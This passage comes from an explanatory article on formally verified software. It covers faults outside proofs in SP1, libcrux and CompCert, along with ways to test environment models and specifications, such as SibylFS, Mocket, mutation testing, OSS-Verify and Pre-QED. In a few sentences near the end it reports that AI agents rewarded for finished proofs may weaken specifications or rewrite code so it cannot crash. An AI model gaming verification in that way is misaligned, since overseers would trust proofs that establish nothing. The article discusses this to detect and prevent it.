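The JALR instruction makes a program jump to an address. The processor computes that address by adding two numbers and setting the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the second step, then required the address to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1001, for instance, the program should jump to 1000. SP1 kept 1001, which is not a multiple of 4, so it could not produce a certificate.

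The theorem about JALR was still true, because one of its hypotheses was that the sum is already a multiple of 4. Setting the last bit of such a sum to zero changes nothing, so the hypothesis excluded every input on which the missing step would have mattered. By contrast, Fang and Xiong's agent had proved that in its own version of JALR, the last bit of the new address is always zero.

The fault could prevent SP1 from certifying a valid program, which the verification project had not aimed to rule out. It could not make SP1 certify a false result. Compilers rarely produce such jumps, and Succinct fixed the fault in its next release.

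After this discovery, Alex Hicks used a language model to list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. The audit turned up a theorem whose hypotheses contradicted each other, so it was true but established nothing. The specifications for four instructions that load two or four bytes described loading a single byte. Other proofs were unfinished or missing. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. A missing proof does not imply a fault in the system, and the instruction whose theorem had contradictory hypotheses worked properly.

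The JALR fault does not fit the pattern of faults in code at the edges. The theorem was about the faulty equations themselves, and only one line in its hypotheses excluded the failing inputs from the proof.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that specializes in verified software, develops the cryptography library libcrux. In November 2025, a user found that the library produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the difference to an unverified substitute for a processor instruction. The substitute passed the wrong arguments and corrupted a hash function.

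The same post, from a firm that sells security audits, lists five more faults in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse a value that encryption must never repeat. In another, the verified decryption code correctly reported an error, but an unverified wrapper crashed the program instead of passing the error on.

Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's account a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He says the company has verified "many of their core modules" for two newer algorithms, but not all of libcrux. The library's wrappers and the processor-specific functions that come with the Rust compiler are unverified, and users must also trust the compiler and the verification tools. He acknowledges two of the reported bugs, both in unverified code, and writes that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified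 code."

Symbolic Software replied on the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which alleges three faults, two of them in the specification of ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, and it should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The first error is a wrong constant. A program can round *a*/*N* to the nearest whole number by adding half of *N* before dividing and dropping the remainder. ML-KEM's compression step divides by 3,329, so it should add 1,664. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, where *d* is the number of bits in the compressed value, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. According to Symbolic Software, the specification adds 1,664 in both steps. For *d* = 1, the value 0 then decompresses to 1,664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

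If the quoted line is accurate, the arithmetic supports the allegation, but Symbolic Software overstates it slightly. It claims that the result is wrong for every input at all five values of *d* it lists. At *d* = 11, however, 1,664/2,048 rounds down to 0, so an input of 0 still decompresses correctly.

The second alleged fault is a missing conversion, which makes the specification add polynomials in two incompatible representations. In the first two cases, Symbolic Software found that the Rust code that runs was correct. The third is a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

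A proof that compared the correct code with the wrong specification should have failed. Symbolic Software says nobody ran the comparison, because Cryspen's build settings accepted the proofs of the relevant modules without checking them. It also reports that Cryspen's status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, while a comment in the file gave a lower status. Bhargavan states that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but his post appeared before these allegations and does not answer them.

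His sentence about bugs in the verified code could still be true, since none of the three findings is a fault in running code. But if Symbolic Software is right, a customer who relied on the status page would have believed in proofs that no computer had checked.

### How typical are these cases?

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 30 verified systems in real use, from compilers to aircraft controls. Twenty-two of the teams had to depend on some unverified code. Relying on unverified code is therefore normal, but the survey did not count faults, so it cannot show how often that code fails.

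CoCon, a system for managing conference paper reviews, has a proof that it keeps confidential information from unauthorized users. During its second conference, a bug in the unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. Independent reviewers found five specification bugs in Ironclad Apps, a set of verified server programs, including two in the specification of a standard hash function.

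Bhargavan, a developer of the older verified cryptography library HACL*, describes its bugs from memory rather than from a count. In nine years of use, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. Users more often reported bugs in the supporting C code, which had about 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 lines of verified source.

Huang and colleagues warn that published papers usually report successful projects. They also had difficulty finding out whether teams verified later updates, which matters because changes can introduce faults, as the optimization in FSCQ did.

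### Why the pattern could mislead

Testers in the 2017 study may have found faults in shims because they looked there. That worry applies less to the later cases, because Csmith was aimed at verified code, and CrashMonkey and the lean-zip fuzzers tested whole programs from the outside. But the method still affects which faults are found. A fuzzer can reveal a crash or a lost file, but not that a theorem is too weak. Apart from JALR, the specification faults in SP1, libcrux and Ironclad Apps were all found by a person or a language model reading the specification. The number of known faults in each location therefore partly depends on how much fuzzing and reading people have done.

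Publication is also selective. A blogger who fuzzes a verified program and finds no faults has little to write about, and Fang and Xiong reported their null result only as a check in a paper on another subject. Nobody can calculate from these cases what share of verified systems have faults at their boundaries. Still, selective publication does not easily explain why the reported faults are outside the proofs. A wrong answer from properly proven code would imply something like a fault in the proof kernel, and it would attract more attention than any of these cases.

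The most serious difficulty is partly logical. If a proved property is violated, some assumption must be false, so the fault must be outside the proof. Finding that all faults were outside the proof is therefore informative only if people drew the boundary before they looked for faults. For CompCert they had, since the optimizers already had proofs when Csmith ran. In the post on lean-zip, the blogger counts the handling of ZIP archives as verified code when describing the set-up, but explains after the archive parser crashes that it was never verified. SP1's announcement included JALR, but the theorem excluded the inputs that failed. For libcrux, Symbolic Software found three conflicting records of what was verified.

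Engineers can avoid this by recording, before testing starts, which files and properties the proof covers and what it assumes. A fault within that scope would then count against the proof, or at least against its description.

The table below sorts the faults by location. Some placements are a matter of judgement. CompCert's front end is a shim only in a loose sense, and the Lean runtime counts as toolchain because it becomes part of every compiled program. None of these efforts tested the hardware.

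| Location of fault | System | Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary shim | CompCert | Six bugs in the front end that produced wrong code | Random programs, compared across compilers; about six CPU-years |
| Boundary shim | FSCQ | Saved data lost after a crash | 300 generated tests with simulated crashes |
| Boundary shim | lean-zip | Archive parser runs out of memory | 105,823,818 fuzzing executions |
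| Boundary shim | libcrux | Corrupted hashes on some processors; wrapper that crashes on an error | A user's comparison of two computers; code review |
| Boundary shim | CoCon | Possible privacy violations through the web interface | Real use |
| Environment model | CompCert | Two bugs from a missing size limit in the PowerPC model | The same random programs |
| Specification | SP1 Hypercube | Hypothesis that excludes the inputs on which JALR fails | 64 standard tests |
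| Specification | SP1 Hypercube | One empty theorem; wrong specifications for four instructions | Audit with a language model |
| Specification | libcrux (alleged) | Wrong constant; missing conversion | Reading |
| Specification | Ironclad Apps | Five bugs | Independent review |
| Toolchain | lean-zip | Buffer overflow in the Lean runtime | The same 105,823,818 executions |
| Toolchain | libcrux (alleged) | False lemma accepted without a check | Reading |
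| Verified code, outside the proved property | CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 | Back end stops with an internal error | Random programs |
| No fault found | RISC-V interpreter | None | 98.2 million fuzzing inputs; 265 tests |
| No fault found | Yxv6 | None | 300 generated tests with simulated crashes |

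## How are boundary code and environment models tested?

Engineers can test what a proof assumes about boundary shims, and about the world beyond them, once they have written those assumptions precisely enough for a computer to check. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the assumption as an executable check, a program that reads a record of what happened and reports whether the model permits it.
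2. Generate situations that the model permits, including ones that ordinary use seldom produces.
3. Run the real component in those situations and record what it does.
4. Report any behaviour that the model excludes.

Suppose the online shop's engineers have also proved that no order is refunded twice. In their environment model, a "refused" answer from the payment service means that no money has moved. A tester sends refund calls, cuts the connection partway through some of them, and compares each answer that reaches the checker with the payment service's ledger. In one run, the answer is "refused" but the ledger shows a payment. The agent would then retry the refund, and the customer would get the money twice.

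Two different faults could cause this. If the model has a third answer, "unknown", for interrupted calls, then the shim broke its contract by reporting "refused" instead, and a programmer can repair it. If the model has no such answer, the shim had nothing correct to report. The model omits something that really happens, so the engineers must extend it and redo the proof, which may no longer succeed. The test result looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to investigate which fault caused it.

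The model permits a set of behaviours *M*, and the real component can show a set *R*. The proof assumes *R* ⊆ *M*, so testers look for a behaviour that is in *R* but not in *M*. Behaviours only in *M* do not invalidate the conclusion, but they make the proof harder because it has to cover cases that never arise. A model that permits everything would pass every test, but nobody could prove anything useful with it.

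### SibylFS: comparing file systems with a model

*SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) applied this procedure to file systems. Programs use a file system through calls such as "open", "write" and "rename", which are described in a written standard called POSIX. SibylFS is a formal model of these calls that can also check whether the model permits a recorded sequence of calls and responses.

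POSIX often allows several results for the same call, so a test cannot compare each result with a single expected one. If a program tries to rename an empty directory to the name of a directory that contains files, the file system may return an error saying either that the target exists or that it is not empty. In one test, SSHFS, which gives access to files on another computer, returned "operation not permitted" instead. SibylFS reported the deviation and continued as if SSHFS had returned an allowed result, so that one fault would not hide later ones.

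The researchers ran 21,070 test scripts on about 40 combinations of operating system and file system. A run takes less than five minutes. On the standard Linux file systems, all but nine scripts gave permitted results, and most of the nine failures were caused by how the tests were isolated from the rest of the machine. Other systems had serious faults. On FreeBSD, for example, one way of opening a symbolic link returned an error but also replaced the link with a new file. POSIX requires a failed call to leave the file system unchanged, and the researchers had proved this about an earlier version of their POSIX model. If a program's proof relied on that requirement, the proof could be valid, but one of its premises would be false when the program ran on FreeBSD.

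Whether a deviation is a fault depends on which model the tester picks. When a program opens a file for appending and then tries to write at a certain position, Linux ignores the position and writes at the end. This violates POSIX but is a long-standing Linux convention. SibylFS therefore has separate variants for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD, and a proof about software for Linux should rely on the Linux variant.

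SibylFS does not model a crash of the whole machine, so it could not have found the fault that made FSCQ lose saved data. It also leaves out physical disk errors and most cases of running out of space. The tests exercise 98% of the relevant lines of the model, but Ridge and colleagues acknowledge that this figure does not account for real behaviour missing from the model. To keep the number of tests finite, they assumed that certain inputs behave alike, for instance that a file's exact name doesn't matter. Their tests would typically miss a file system that treated the name ".snapshot" specially.

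### Mocket: driving code along the paths of a model

The order of events in a distributed system depends on message timing, so a tester who only sends requests will see few of the orders that the model permits. *Model Checking Guided Testing for Distributed Systems* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents Mocket, a tool that controls the order.

Mocket starts from a model of the design written in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps. A model checker lists every state that the model can reach within set limits, and the steps between them. Each path through these states from the initial one can serve as a test. Programmers mark the places in the code that correspond to the model's steps and variables. During a test, Mocket halts each server when it reaches a marked step and lets the steps proceed only in the order of the path. After each step, it compares the server's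 variables with those in the model. Mocket also crashes or restarts a server, drops a message or delivers one twice when the path includes that step. It reports wrong values, missing steps and unexpected steps.

One fault was in Xraft, an implementation of the Raft protocol, in which servers elect a leader by majority vote. The model stores the set of servers that have voted for a candidate, while Xraft stored only their number. A candidate voted for itself and received one other server's vote, which Mocket delivered twice. The model's set still had two members, but Xraft's count rose to three, and the candidate became leader without a majority. Mocket took about a minute to find the fault.

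Wang and colleagues found a total of seven bugs, three of them new, in the code of Xraft, another Raft implementation and the coordination service ZooKeeper. They also found two faults in the official Raft specification. In one, a server fails to answer a message in one of the three cases where it should. They say the faults did not affect the verification of the design but led the model to produce steps and states that never occur in real servers. Mocket's reports do not show whether the code or the model is wrong, so the researchers investigated each one by hand. Some were false alarms caused by their own mistakes in writing the model or marking the code.

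Such testing is slow. For ZooKeeper, 44,361 tests took 123 hours, and one bug appeared only after 29 hours, in a test with 51 steps. Even then, the tests used at most five servers, five injected faults and three client requests.

### Cedar: generating inputs that matter

Cedar's differential tests compare its proven Lean model with the Rust code. They are only useful if the inputs exercise the main logic of both. Each input consists of rules, data about users and resources, and a request.

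If a program generated these three parts independently, most rules would mention users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests would cover little except error handling. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore generate a schema first, which describes the kinds of users, resources and actions. They then generate data that fits it, and finally rules and requests that use the data. A second generator allows conditions with type errors, such as comparing a number with a user, because error handling needs testing too.

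In a typical run of the first generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". Even millions of requests with such conditions would show little about how the code evaluates nontrivial ones. The developers noticed this problem even though an earlier generator already reached every line of the code under test. They added a generator that builds expressions of many types, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

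| Method | What it checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Properties of the validator, which checks rules for type errors | 4 |
| Differential testing | Rust and Lean make the same authorization decision | 6 |
| Differential testing | Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Property testing | Printing a rule and parsing it again gives the same rule | 6 |
| Property testing | The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
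| Property testing | Rules that pass the validator cause no type errors | 3 |
| Property testing | Random bytes do not crash the parser | 0 |

Ten of the 21 bugs found by testing were disagreements between the model and the code, and the fault was not always in the code. In one case, the model rejected "::", which is a valid internet address. In another, the model and the code measured the length of a string in different units, and the developers removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

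They also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators failed to produce, three involved malformed rules or schemas, which the generators did not systematically create, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The developers found it when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes, and they think random testing had almost no chance of finding it. For code such as the shop's request parser, malformed inputs would be the biggest worry because an attacker can influence the text it receives.

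### Amazon's authorization engine: comparison with real traffic

Generated inputs are only as varied as the generator allows. Amazon had another source of test inputs when it replaced the engine that decides whether to allow requests to its cloud services. The old engine, written in Java, handled about a billion requests per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how Amazon wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved that it meets a specification, and translated it into Java. The new engine was meant to behave exactly like the old one, so the proof was useful only if the specification described the old engine correctly. The proof also relied on about 1,500 lines of axioms about Java's standard libraries.

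The team first compared an executable version of the specification with the old engine on generated inputs and found 13 differences. After completing the new engine, they ran it in shadow mode, in which the old engine still made the real decisions while the new one processed the same requests, and the software recorded any disagreement. During 2023, they raised the share of requests compared from 0.1% to 100%.

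This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools. For example, the specification left milliseconds out of dates, but the old engine used them and so sometimes reached a different decision. The developers had omitted milliseconds to keep the specification simple, reasoning that they could not matter when a policy change can take seconds to spread through a worldwide system. Other mismatches involved unusual cases of wildcard matching and Unicode text.

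The team deployed eight versions in shadow mode, and the last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, or about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests per second. It went live in 2024, while the old engine ran in shadow mode for another month, and no further differences appeared. Many of the requests were presumably almost identical, so the number exaggerates the variety of what the team tested. The comparison also tested only whether the engines agreed, which was the goal, so the new engine would be expected to repeat any wrong decisions the old one made.

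### Writing assumptions so that people can examine them

All these tests need a written assumption, but in many proofs the assumptions about the environment are scattered through supporting code. *Unlocking the Power of Environment Assumptions for Unit Proofs* (Priya, Kahsai and Gurfinkel, 2024) adapts a solution from ordinary testing. Programmers often test a function with a *mock*, a short stand-in for the code it calls. A *verification mock*, or vMock, does the same for a proof, except that it can return any value within stated limits, and the verifier considers all of them.

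Their example is a function in Trusty, a protected environment on Android phones for sensitive programs. The function asks the system for the length of an incoming message, reads the message into a buffer, and passes it to an application. The researchers modelled the system in three ways:

- A **fake** is a simplified working replica with its own queue of messages. The proof succeeded, but a fake takes a lot of work to build and can contain bugs of its own.
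- With **function summaries**, each call returns an arbitrary permitted value, regardless of earlier calls. The proof failed, because the length reported first might have nothing to do with the length of the message read afterwards.
- A **mock** remembers the reported length and uses it again when the function reads the message. This was enough for the proof.

The failed proof revealed an unstated assumption that the reported length must not exceed the length the system uses when it reads the message. This assumption takes a line or two in the mock, so a reviewer can question it and a tester can compare the two lengths on a real phone. However, the researchers wrote the mock to suit this one function, and they admit that it also assumes a certain order of calls. Engineers can adjust a mock until the proof succeeds, so a successful proof is not evidence that the mock is realistic.

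A change to Lean in August 2026 illustrates the whole procedure. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which are approximate. Lean's logic previously treated arithmetic on these numbers as opaque, so users could prove almost nothing about a program's numerical results. In version 4.33, Lean (2026) added a formal model of this arithmetic, and users can now prove, for instance, that 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3. Compiled programs still use the processor's own arithmetic, so there is a new assumption that the processor and the model agree. Lean's developers tested it by comparing the two on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a test suite for floating-point arithmetic. They also rewrote the function that converts decimal numbers to floating point, which passes more than five million tests from another outside collection.

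### Checking assumptions during operation

A runtime monitor checks an assumption under the conditions the system meets in use, which may include conditions that testers did not create before deployment. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to derive such monitors from proofs about vehicles, robots and other machines controlled by software.

The proof has the form

A → [α]P,

which means that if condition A is true at the start, then P is true after every possible run of the model α. The model describes both the control software and the physical world. During operation, the monitor takes the measured state before a control cycle, ω, and the measured state after it, ν, and checks whether α could have led from ω to ν. If it could, and A was true in ω, then P is true in ν. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains, the new state "inherits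 the safety proof". To repeat this in every cycle, engineers can prove a condition that serves as both A and P, so that each successful check prepares the next.

As a simplified example, suppose the model of a braking car assumes that the brakes reduce its speed by at least 4 metres per second every second. If the speed is *v* before a cycle of *t* seconds and *v*⁺ afterwards, the monitor checks that

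*v*⁺ ≤ *v* − 4*t*.

According to the model, a car braking from 20 metres per second should be going no faster than 19.6 after a tenth of a second. If the sensor reads 19.9, the reading matches no run of the model, perhaps because the road is icy.

How the monitor can respond to a failure depends on which part of the model failed. If the control software chooses a command that the model does not allow, the monitor can block it before it reaches the brakes or motor and substitute a safe one. The proof still applies because the car carries out only permitted commands. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes how a monitor can protect a car with an unverified controller in this way.

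An icy road is harder to handle, because the monitor detects it only from its effect on the car. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the monitor detects such a violation as early as possible, and that a fallback could still recover *in the model* if it took over when the violation began. But the real car is already on a road that the model does not describe, and a fallback that brakes relies on the assumption that has just failed. Engineers therefore need a fallback that depends on fewer assumptions, such as keeping a larger distance from the start, or they have to accept that the monitor can only warn and record. The monitor also adds the sensors to the trusted base, because it compares their measurements with the model and cannot detect ice if the speed reading is wrong.

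Software systems can use the same idea with logs. An article in ACM Queue describes PObserve, a tool from 2023 that Amazon's engineers use to check logs from testing and production against a formal specification. The shop could match every payment in the ledger with an "allow" decision from its checker. A payment without a match would reveal a path around the checker, but only after the first forbidden refund had gone out. The shop could then freeze refunds until somebody found the path.

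### When testers share the modeller's blind spots

People who leave something out of a model are likely to leave it out of the tests too, especially if they derive the tests from the model. Wang and colleagues did not drop or duplicate messages when they tested ZooKeeper, because the designers of its protocol had never mentioned that it could handle either fault.

ZooKeeper also shows how much a respected model can omit. When a server receives a message from a new leader, it updates a number that identifies the leader's term, records outstanding transactions and sends a reply. The official system model treats all this as one indivisible step, but in the real code a separate thread does the recording, and a crash can happen partway through. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues modelled such details and found six severe bugs (*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*,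 2025). They also inspected models of five other systems, which often leave out concurrency within a single server. A test tool that follows the coarser model would crash servers only between the model's steps, so it would probably miss bugs that need a crash during a step. More detail makes checking slower, though, and checking even the official model would not finish in ten days, so Ouyang and colleagues model one part of the system finely and the rest coarsely.

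Recorded traffic partly answers the objection because nobody has to think up the test cases. Amazon's developers had considered milliseconds and wrongly decided that they were irrelevant, so they were unlikely to test for them. Real requests exposed the mistake. But recorded traffic can miss rare cases, like any sample of ordinary use, and most new systems have no trusted predecessor to supply the right answer for each request.

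Independent testers help for a similar reason. Berkeley TestFloat predates Lean's model, and the standard RISC-V tests that exposed the JALR fault in SP1 Hypercube were not written to suit its proofs. In Cedar, the disagreement about string length surfaced because the developers had written the same function twice and made different choices.

Deliberately causing failures, known as fault injection, requires less imagination than predicting how they might arise. A tester can make a disk write fail, as the PK fuzzer does, without knowing why it would fail in practice. The list of faults to inject is still a kind of model, and Mocket's list has only four faults. But testers don't have to tie the faults to the steps of the model they are testing. If they crash a ZooKeeper server at random moments, they may hit the gap between updating the number and recording the transactions without having thought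 of it, although this could take a great many attempts.

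## How is a specification tested?

A verifier checks a program only against its specification, so it can't detect when the specification differs from what the engineers wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that this problem gets worse when AI agents write the specification as well as the proof. An agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the specification instead of finding the bug.

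Consider a function that sorts a list of numbers. In a language such as Dafny, its specification has a *precondition*, which limits the inputs the function must handle, and a *postcondition*, which relates the output to the input. A first attempt might have no precondition and the following postcondition, where *n* is the length of the output:

for all *i* and *j* with 0 ≤ *i* < *j* < *n*, out[*i*] ≤ out[*j*].

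A specification for a sorting function may require the output to be in order without requiring it to be a rearrangement of the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], such a specification permits [1, 2, 3], but also [7, 7] and the empty list. A function that always returns the empty list would pass verification.

The table shows how this fault and three other common ones could arise in the sorting specification, next to cases from systems discussed earlier.

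| Fault | In the sorting specification | In a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The output need not contain the input's numbers | IronFleet's missing exactly-once guarantee |
| Wrong constant | The comparison starts at *i* = 1, so the first number can be anything | The alleged rounding error in libcrux's specification |
| Vacuous statement | No list satisfies the precondition | The SP1 theorem with contradictory hypotheses |
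| Too narrow a scope | The precondition excludes lists with repeated numbers | SP1's theorem about JALR |

A well-meant repair can make a specification's scope too narrow. Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, but its author writes < instead of ≤ when comparing neighbouring numbers. No output is then correct for [2, 2], so every attempt at a proof fails. The quickest way to make the proof succeed is to add a precondition that excludes repeated numbers, but the function may then do anything with [2, 2].

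### Running the specification on known cases

Engineers can often compile a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and reports whether the specification permits the pair. A tester then gives the program correct answers, which it should accept, and wrong ones, which it should reject. The sorting specification correctly accepts [1, 2, 3] as the answer for [3, 1, 2], but it also accepts the empty list, which shows that it doesn't require the output to keep every element of the input.

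Testers need to include wrong answers because a specification that permits any output would pass a test that used only correct ones. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. The function's postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so a version that returned 0 for [5, 3, 7] passed verification.

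Correct answers can expose the opposite fault, a specification that is too strict. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programs in Lean, a language model wrote a precondition that a number *k* must be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list. A test case in which the two were equal exposed the mistake, because the precondition should have allowed that.

The method depends on having the right test cases. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which AI agents write specifications, programs and proofs, and every program must pass the examples in the problem description. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.82% on another. A faulty test could also cause a failure, so these figures only roughly measure how often the specifications were wrong.

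### Changing the program to see whether the proof fails

The PK toolkit's random changes to IronFleet were an early use of mutation on a verified system. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) developed the idea into a general tool with 40 kinds of change modelled on common programming errors. As with PK, a changed program that still passes verification may mean the specification is too weak.

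If a program still passes verification after part of it is changed, its specification may be too weak. One study gives the example of a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays, but didn't require every shared element to be in the result. When the block that adds elements was deleted, the function always returned an empty list and still passed. The study ran its tool on 794 programs, and manual inspection of 284 of the changes that still passed led to five weak specifications.

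Inspection takes time because some changes have no effect on what a program does. DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, therefore runs the original and the changed program on generated inputs and looks for a difference. In one case, a function counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. A version that always returns 0 also passes verification, because the postcondition requires only a non-negative number. VeriEquivBench, the benchmark that contained this specification, had labelled it strong. Of the specifications labelled strong in the benchmark's single-function files, 70.2% were weak.

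"Weak" here means that the specification permits more than one output for some valid input, which isn't always a fault. If a program sorts customers by age, two people of the same age can reasonably appear in either order. A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, one that requires descending order permits exactly one output for each list of numbers, but it is wrong if the user wanted ascending order.

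### Proving consequences that should follow

Another approach is to write down facts that should follow from a correct specification and try to prove them from the specification alone. For example, a sorted list should be as long as the original and start with the original's smallest number. Neither fact follows from the first attempt above, because an empty list meets that specification whatever the original contains.

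Silva and colleagues use this approach to show that a specification is strong. Let *P*(*x*) mean that *x* satisfies the precondition, and *Q*(*x*, *y*) that the postcondition permits output *y* for input *x*. They try to prove

*P*(*x*) ∧ *Q*(*x*, *y*₁) ∧ *Q*(*x*, *y*₂) → *y*₁ = *y*₂.

The test is a small Dafny program that calls the function twice with the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks the assertion using only the function's specification, so the proof can't rely on the function's code. The first sorting specification fails because the results *y*₁ and *y*₂ could be the empty list and [7, 7]. If the specification also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, the assertion holds, since a list of numbers has only one ascending order.

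A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean the specification is wrong, because the proof may only be missing a step. For example, Dafny does not always infer automatically that two sequences are equal when all their elements are equal, so somebody sometimes has to add that step.

### Looking for vacuity

A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Testers can check for this by asking the verifier to prove "false" from the hypotheses. If the proof succeeds, the hypotheses are contradictory. DafnyCert includes this check. But a solver can fail to find a contradiction, so an input that satisfies every hypothesis is more convincing evidence that they are consistent.

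Tolmach and Klaus cite a case in which researchers asked an AI system to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 45.) The system made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. Asking for a value of *x* that satisfies 3ˣ = 5 would have exposed the fault at once.

Some verified programs have hardly any specification to test. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's system for generating verified code and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had established that the program terminates and is well formed, but not that it computes the right answer. The prompt didn't ask for postconditions, so the 99.1% doesn't measure how many programs were correct.

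### Writing the specification twice

Two people can also write the specification separately from the same informal description. They then try to prove the two versions equivalent, or run both on generated cases and look for differences. A second author of the sorting specification might write that each position *i* must hold the *i*-th smallest number of the input. The two versions would differ on the empty list, and someone would have to decide which is right.

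Comparing a specification with a second version written by someone else can catch a mistake that the first author would never have thought to test for. It takes roughly twice the work, though, and can't reveal a misunderstanding that both authors share. An older system can sometimes serve as the second version, as Amazon's previous authorization engine did.

### OSS-Verify: fuzz tests turned into theorems

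Testing specifications matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents OSS-Verify, a project with the company Theorem that proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project derived its specifications from existing *fuzz harnesses* instead of having people write new ones. A fuzz harness, which many open-source projects already maintain, is a short program that passes generated bytes to the library. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem stating that the program does not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB.

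It first compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that make invalid memory accesses cause a crash. Software then combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process to produce the theorem. An AI agent, Claude, writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If the agent finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. Because an agent could cheat by rewriting the library so that it trivially cannot crash, the developers penalized and audited repairs.

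The project covered 239 entry points (the functions where the harnesses start) and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. The trusted base has three parts:

1. The harness and the theorem express the right idea of correctness.
2. The models of RISC-V and of single-threaded Linux processes match real processors and real Linux.
3. Rocq's proof checker is sound, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that it runs on work correctly.

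The proof is about the library's compiled machine code, so the compiler is not on the list. For the same reason, the proof does not cover the library compiled for a different processor.

### Pre-QED: what happens on the second read

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) objects to the first assumption. It argues that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so a proof about the harness covers one way of using the library. Its example is a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces and stores the total length of the data, *cap*, and the current position, *pos*. When a client requests more bytes than remain, the library should reduce the request to *cap* − *pos*, but it mistakenly reduces it to *cap*.

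The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. During that single read *pos* is 0, so *cap* − *pos* equals *cap* and the mistake has no effect. The theorem is true for every input. But a client with a 64-byte stream might ask for 40 bytes twice:

| Read | *pos* before | Bytes left | Bytes copied | *pos* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
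| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 80 |

Because 40 is less than 64, the library does not reduce the second request and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. The client did nothing wrong, since clients normally read from such a library in pieces.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with a *verification harness*, which treats its input as a list of instructions. One byte selects an operation (open, read or close) and the next supplies its argument. The harness skips calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash would then be the client's fault. A proof that the harness never crashes covers every sequence of calls it can produce. These include two reads of 40 bytes, so an attempted proof would fail and expose the mistake.

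AI agents built verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs were public. On average, these harnesses call 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which many programs rely on for encryption, are missing because each has more than 2,000 functions and its harness would be too large to review properly. For each library, one agent wrote the harness, another expressed the permitted order of calls in temporal logic, and the system then reconciled the two. Both agents started from rules that a single agent had extracted, so they could share its errors even though the process resembles writing the specification twice.

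A verification harness is a specification, and its scope can also be too narrow. The one for the example library allows only one open stream at a time, although Lim and colleagues say that legal clients may have several. It can request at most 63 bytes per read, so it never makes the 64-byte request that the original fuzz harness made. Its single-byte argument limits streams to 255 bytes. The code is only an illustration, but a proof about it would not cover "every well-behaved client".

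Verification harnesses are also harder to prove correct. With a fixed sequence of calls, the prover can follow the program from start to finish. With sequences of any length, it needs an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after every legal call, and must show that each function preserves it. In the example, the invariant is *pos* ≤ *cap*, which the second read breaks by moving *pos* to 80. For a real library, the invariant must describe complicated structures in memory, and the agent has to prove that the machine code preserves it. Lim and colleagues released their harnesses as open challenges and report no proofs of them. Testers can already use the harnesses for fuzzing, and the researchers say that doing so revealed new bugs, though they don't say how many.

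### How common are faulty formal statements?

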